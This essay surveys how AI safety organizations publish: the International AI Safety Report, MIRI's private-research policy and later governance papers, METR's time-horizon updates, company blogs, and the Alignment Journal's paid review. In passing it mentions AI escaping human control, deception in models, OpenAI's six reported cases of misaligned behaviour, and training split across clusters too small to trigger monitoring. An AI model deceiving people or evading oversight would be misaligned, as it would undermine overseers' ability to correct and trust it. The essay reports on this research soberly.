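The writers seem to distinguish between sources, but mostly by commercial interest. They mark some references with an asterisk, including an Anthropic preprint on training a helpful and harmless assistant. An OpenAI paper on a similar subject, which NeurIPS accepted, has no asterisk, and neither do the three nonprofit publications. The asterisks seem mainly to mark company work not published in a reviewed venue, though a few preprints with many university authors also have them. In this respect, the writers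 treat a nonprofit's preprint much like a university's.

They also accepted nonprofits as organizations. Charlotte Stix of Apollo and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, were in the writing group. Adam Gleave, Dan Hendrycks and Marius Hobbhahn were among the informal reviewers. Some contributors doubt predictions of catastrophe, including Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who helped write the report, and his colleague Arvind Narayanan, who was a senior adviser. People with very different views of the danger could therefore contribute.

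Bengio and colleagues were much more cautious about the concern itself, concluding that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas. They acknowledged that the evidence for some future risks came from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Their report makes no policy recommendations and carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Governments have accepted that the possibility of catastrophe deserves an official assessment, which does not mean they consider catastrophe likely.

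The Australian government's use of the report is fairly typical. The Department of Industry's web page, *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, updated June 2026), presents the report as scientific information to support policymaking. This is weak evidence of independent approval, because Australia had a representative on the advisory panel.

The choice of subject also affects whose work governments see. Roytburg and Miller complained that the first edition, from January 2025, largely neglected bias and fairness. This seems exaggerated, since the first edition covered bias, privacy and copyright, according to the second. The complaint fits the second edition better, because Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, which safety nonprofits mostly study.

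### Did papers or events come first?

Governments became interested before most of the newer nonprofits had published much. When leaders met at Bletchley Park in November 2023, FAR.AI, METR and Apollo had been publishing for at most a little over a year. The release of ChatGPT a year earlier is a more plausible cause of the summit than anything these groups had written.

Transformer links university departments' growing interest in AI safety to transformative AI becoming a mainstream idea, and reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. Ahmed and colleagues give some of the credit to FTX money and note that the debate over existential risk went global in under a year. Peer review and citations rarely change a field's reputation that quickly.

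Roytburg and Miller credit *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 preprint by Dario Amodei and five others, with turning philosophical worries about AI into a technical agenda. It listed five problems, such as preventing harmful side effects, that machine learning researchers could work on without first accepting an argument about extinction. A research programme therefore already existed when language models made the subject urgent. But David Krueger remembers most academics still dismissing alignment for years after 2016, so the preprint can't have been enough by itself to make the work legitimate.

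Papers probably mattered more once people were paying attention and deciding whose work to use. The 91 references in the international report include web pages and company documents, but no posts from LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. The subject matter may partly explain this, since few forum posts are the best source on how companies train AI models. A fairer comparison would look at safety questions that researchers had discussed in both papers and posts, and check which of the two officials cited.

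## Why do some groups refuse the norms, and what do they use instead?

MIRI rejected machine learning publication norms most completely, by keeping most of its results private from 2018. METR and the AI companies publish, but often on their own websites, because conferences are slow. Some theorists want peer review but think machine learning conferences review their subject badly, so they have started a journal.

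### MIRI's case for private research

MIRI called this policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organization unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, and his colleagues explained the reasons in a post for MIRI.

Soares described the goal of the research as "deconfusion", which means making it possible to think about a subject without talking nonsense. His example was a child who hears that 8 plus infinity is still infinity, subtracts infinity from both sides, and concludes that 8 equals 0. Mathematicians eventually developed concepts that avoid this mistake, and ordinary students can now learn them. MIRI wanted equally clear concepts for what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a task.

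Soares thought it wasn't very useful for MIRI to share its work early. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electromagnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could wait for the equations. Soares thought MIRI was still at the stage of Faraday's notes. Machine learning researchers weren't using its theories, and readers of its papers often misunderstood why it had written them. MIRI was in a hurry, so he preferred to spend the time on research instead of explaining and defending intuitions to a wide audience.

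Soares also worried that MIRI's insights might help people build more capable AI. Some insights might resemble interval arithmetic, in which a computer stores a lower and an upper bound for each number instead of one approximate value. This tracks rounding errors but doesn't make calculations faster, so a similar discovery about alignment would be safe to publish. Others might resemble probability theory, which can't recognize a cat in a picture by itself, but which researchers relied on to develop the methods that can. Soares couldn't tell in advance which kind an insight would be, so he favored long delays before publishing.

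He admitted that this matters less if powerful AI is close, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to affect how companies build it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close it was, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if powerful AI arrived soon.

The last reason was psychological. Researchers who expected to publish their ideas avoided some of them because they would first have to work out whether those ideas were dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. This is weak evidence for secrecy, since retreats also free people from interruptions. Under the new policy, researchers could share an idea with colleagues and assess its danger only if they wanted to release it.

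Soares also complained that he knew of no AI venue where a researcher could report having been confused about something and now being a little less confused. Such results often seem obvious once someone has stated them, so they don't impress reviewers. He apologized that his own papers for academic venues had poorly explained what he had been confused about, and said that trying to publish had obscured the main point of the research.

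### What outsiders lost

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would struggle more to recruit researchers and get useful criticism. Other researchers couldn't build on its results, and donors would have more trouble telling whether the work deserved their money. He thought MIRI could now accept these drawbacks because funding had become less of a constraint, and its larger grants in 2019 and 2020 suggest he was right.

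The more serious objection is that secrecy makes mistakes harder to notice. In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the new research to die out soon, and that some of his colleagues hoped it would lead to progress on every basic alignment problem. In December 2020 he reported that the research had largely failed. Outsiders couldn't check either judgment. Reviewers might not have seen the problem sooner, but a public record would have shown other groups what MIRI had tried.

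Soares's own account of logical induction, MIRI's theory of probabilities for mathematical statements, also supports writing papers. He wrote that its authors had become less confused while writing the paper. A private group can get this benefit from careful internal papers, but no deadline or outside reader forces it to make time for them.

### MIRI publishes again, on another subject

MIRI now puts most of its effort into warning the public and governments about superintelligent AI. According to *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, it had about seven people working on communications and a governance team, and was doing "a small amount" of technical alignment research. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3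 million for research, a category that now covers most of its governance work.

The governance team writes machine learning papers. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes six that the team presented at an ICML workshop in Seoul, where one won the best paper award. The winning paper, by Naci Cankaya, is about checking what a data centre's chips have computed. Inspectors can run the same inputs again and compare the outputs, but small rounding differences usually force them to accept an approximate match, which leaves room to hide information. Cankaya showed that inspectors can reproduce the outputs exactly if they know how the owner set up the hardware and software.

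Robi Rahman's paper on training AI models across many small clusters of chips would be useful to anyone drafting a law. He simulated this method and found that it could take a model past 10^26 operations, the highest threshold in current regulation, with less than $4 billion of hardware in clusters that would each be too small to trigger monitoring.

These are workshop papers, which usually get a lighter review than main conference papers. Soder and Wei, who proposed the workshop, wrote in *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research* that the field lacks a consistent, dedicated venue. MIRI's governance team publishes quicker pieces on its own blog, where in September 2026 it posted answers to common questions about verifying chip use.

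MIRI's reasons for secrecy mostly don't apply to this research. A method for checking data centres is unlikely to make AI more capable, and rival governments won't rely on one that their experts can't inspect. Publishing suits MIRI's new subject and audience, but that doesn't mean MIRI now thinks its private theoretical work should have been public.

MIRI still doesn't want donors to judge it only by work that is easy to assess. A comment on MIRI's behalf under *MIRI’s 2025 fundraiser* asked for money from donors who would let it try unusual projects without justifying each one in detail. MIRI later reported that the fundraiser brought in $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds, against a target of $6 million. Donors may have wanted clearer evidence of results, but this was also MIRI's first fundraiser in six years, and some earlier donors may have cared more about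 alignment research than public campaigns.

### METR's running tracker

METR publishes openly, but much of its work never goes through a conference. One example is its time-horizon measure, which it introduced in a paper in March 2025. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time.

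Most of the later revisions appeared on METR's website. In January 2026 METR's post *Time Horizon 1.1* gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes. In March METR corrected its modelling, which reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%. METR also keeps a web page with the latest results, where by May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

If METR had submitted its January figures to a conference, reviewers might still have been reading them when METR corrected them in March. METR can also put a warning next to the number it applies to on its own website.

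But a page that keeps changing is hard to cite, because readers may not find the same number there. An official who quoted the January figure in a briefing could look careless in April without having made a mistake. METR also didn't need conference reviewers to approve the new figures before releasing them. Dated posts and version numbers, such as the 1.1 in the title, partly solve the citation problem. METR could solve more of it by keeping every old table online and occasionally submitting a stable version for review.

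### Copying an AI company

Nonprofits that imitate AI companies won't necessarily write conference papers, because the companies often publish research on their own blogs. Anthropic, for example, used its Alignment Science Blog to publish a study of whether AI agents can do alignment research. The agents looked for ways to reduce failures such as deception in another model. Anthropic scored each method by the share it closed of the gap between the model's original safety score and a perfect score, so raising a score from 60% to 90% would count as three-quarters.

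Anthropic also checked whether the best method worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and compared it with ideas from experienced researchers. The report has an introduction, figures and citations, so it follows many machine learning publication norms. But a company can publish a report like this on its blog without waiting for a conference to accept it.

OpenAI now publishes some findings before it fully understands them. In September 2026 it released six reports of misaligned behavior it had seen while training or testing its models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*. Before then, it had often waited until it could combine several cases in one report or add them to a system card. OpenAI warned that the six cases don't show how often such behavior happens. Reviewers might well have asked for data on that, which would have delayed the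 reports considerably.

Mimicry is a less convincing explanation for conference papers, because a nonprofit that copied Anthropic or OpenAI could just put a detailed report on its website. If it also submits the report to ICML, it is probably following universities or its own researchers' training. It may also need the conference more than a company does, since many people will read almost anything OpenAI publishes about its models, but few will look for a new nonprofit's website.

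### From a forum to conference proceedings

The people who started the Alignment Forum in 2018 considered more traditional forms of publishing. According to the EA Forum, they wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested heavily in a conference or journal, but that an online forum promised "faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review".

Demand for a journal continued despite the forum. One was proposed in 2021, but *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) reported that nothing like an academic journal on alignment existed yet. ILIAD is an alignment research conference that was first held in Berkeley in 2024, with about 120 attendees. The organizers wanted a venue for conceptual and mathematical research, which they thought didn't fit well at machine learning conferences.

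The organizers had heard some academics complain that alignment research was sloppy and ignored earlier literature. They had also heard some alignment researchers complain that academics were slow, too impressed by credentials and unwilling to work on the hardest problems. The organizers thought there was substantial truth in many of these criticisms and hoped a shared venue would help.

The first issue of the proceedings contained nine papers and took more than eight months. The organizers called the delay silly and said the process should have taken two months at most. They had asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, chosen at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. Running the reviews was also no one's main job. The trial shows that peer review can be slow and badly matched even at a tiny fraction of NeurIPS's size. The organizers' main worry had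 been getting enough submissions, but they did, and they were happy with the overall quality.

For the second issue, they planned to pay about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, plus $100 to the reviewer who summarized the discussion for readers. Authors could submit papers in any format, including that of a forum post, and could also publish them elsewhere. This would remove much of the work of converting a forum post, although authors might still have to revise their arguments.

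The payments came to about $850 per paper, according to a later post by the Alignment Journal, which grew out of the proceedings. The organizers hadn't yet sent the money or asked reviewers what they thought of the scheme. Reviewers delivered their first reports promptly but replied to authors more slowly after the conference. The payments didn't depend on speed, so the conference deadline may have done more than the money to get the first reports in.

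### Paying reviewers

The Alignment Journal intends to spend more. It tentatively plans to pay $500 to $2,000 for most reviews, or about $3,000 per paper. It estimates that a research paper in the United States usually costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so reviewing would add 1.5% to 6% to that cost.

The table shows how one of its possible payment schemes would apply to a 20-page paper. The reviewer gets $100 plus $20 per page, and the editor can double this amount for an excellent review. The reviewer also gets $100 for each week they finish before the four-week deadline.

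| Part of the payment | Standard review within three weeks | Excellent review within two weeks, with summary |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay | $500 | $500 |
| Extra for quality | $0 | $500 |
| Extra for speed | $100 | $200 |
| Extra for the public summary | $0 | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

The journal recognizes several problems with paying reviewers. An editor trying to save money might favor short papers, and reviewers might argue about whether their work was excellent. Other academics could see the payments as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Some of the best reviewers can't accept payment, including most people who work for government bodies such as UK AISI. The journal would offer to donate their fee to charity, but expects this to motivate them less. It regards the scheme as an experiment and may drop it.

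### Warnings for readers

The Alignment Journal publishes a reviewer abstract with each accepted paper, a public summary that should help readers decide whether the paper is worth their time. The second ILIAD conference tried reviewer abstracts, and the journal reprinted some of the results.

One review concerns a paper by Abram Demski on updateless decision theory, in which an agent acts on the policy it would have chosen before making any observations. Demski examined when such an agent would have no reason to rewrite itself. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, explained why the paper could help people compare decision theories, but warned that the theorems rely on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic".

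Authors don't have to agree with the reviewer abstract, but they can withdraw their paper if the reviewers and editors refuse to change it. So the harshest abstracts may never be published, and reviewers may soften a criticism to avoid wasting everyone's work. The organizers had worried about such conflicts at the ILIAD conference, but very few occurred.

Reviewers are anonymous while they discuss a paper, but under the current plan the journal publishes their names by default if it accepts the paper. It also lists papers under review so that anyone can volunteer to review them. This should attract people interested in the topic, as a forum does, but the editors check volunteers' expertise before they review. The disadvantage is that if a listed paper is never published, readers can guess that the journal rejected it or the authors withdrew it.

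### What the journal accepts

The Alignment Journal's editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, such as theorems and arguments that are "precise enough to be wrong". They reject benchmark and dataset papers without review. They also reject tests of what models can do or tend to do, unless these come with a theoretical or conceptual advance. Most of METR's reports and many of FAR.AI's papers would probably not qualify.

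The journal will consider papers that explain or combine existing ideas well, even if they aren't new in the strict academic sense. It also invites counterexamples and failed attempts to turn an idea into mathematics, as long as the author can explain the failure. The journal is close to the venue Soares said was missing in 2018, but MIRI no longer does much of the research he had in mind.

Authors must first post a preprint under their own names on arXiv or one of four other repositories. This lets other researchers read the paper early, but reviewers can find out who wrote it. The journal makes exceptions for papers that the appropriate repository doesn't allow, which should help authors affected by arXiv's rule on unreviewed surveys and position papers.

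The preprint requirement brings back some of the work that the ILIAD proceedings had removed. The journal's reviewers will read any PDF, and its staff will help with formatting after acceptance. But an author who starts with a forum post still has to turn it into something a repository will accept.

Authors also can't publish the same work in another journal or at a conference. The journal accepted this restriction because archival publications, which provide a permanent version for others to cite, get more respect. But a young researcher may have to give up a possible NeurIPS paper to publish in a journal that hiring committees haven't heard of. The journal does consider substantially extended versions of conference papers, so some authors can publish in both.

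### Who pays for it and who runs it

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also matched donations to MIRI, gave additional money, and NTT Research, a company laboratory, provided in-kind support. The journal aims partly to make the best alignment research legible to outsiders, including funders. Relying on the journal could be much cheaper for a funder than assembling a panel of experts for each grant, as Open Philanthropy did for MIRI in 2016.

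This arrangement won't satisfy critics who object that the same small community funds, writes and judges safety research. The Alignment Journal has partly addressed this by choosing editors from different backgrounds, including professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London, as well as Vanessa Kosoy, a former research associate at MIRI. Its advisers include Paul Christiano and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and works on safety at OpenAI. But many of the editors and advisers already work on alignment, so the choice of reviewers will matter more than who is on the board.

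The journal first invited selected authors to submit papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. As of 7 October, it is unclear whether it has done so or published any papers, so it is too early to say whether paid reviewers are faster or more thorough than unpaid ones.

### More academic, but less like machine learning

The Alignment Journal adopts more academic conventions than most machine learning preprints do. Its organizers plan to give each article a DOI, register the journal under a standard serial number and give awards for the best papers. They are open about wanting legitimacy, and they chose these features partly to attract academics and to make good work easier for outsiders to recognize.

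But the journal rejects several customs of machine learning conferences. It has no annual submission deadline, and it looks for reviewers in neighboring fields instead of relying on the people who submitted papers. It doesn't accept papers for better benchmark scores alone. In these respects it is more like a mathematics or physics journal, and *SciPost Physics* already lets researchers volunteer to review papers.

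The Alignment Journal is closer to professionalization than to adopting academic form for show, because researchers are setting standards for their own field and asking other experts to enforce them. The journal plans to review papers before typesetting them, whereas the Singularity Institute only reformatted its old publications.
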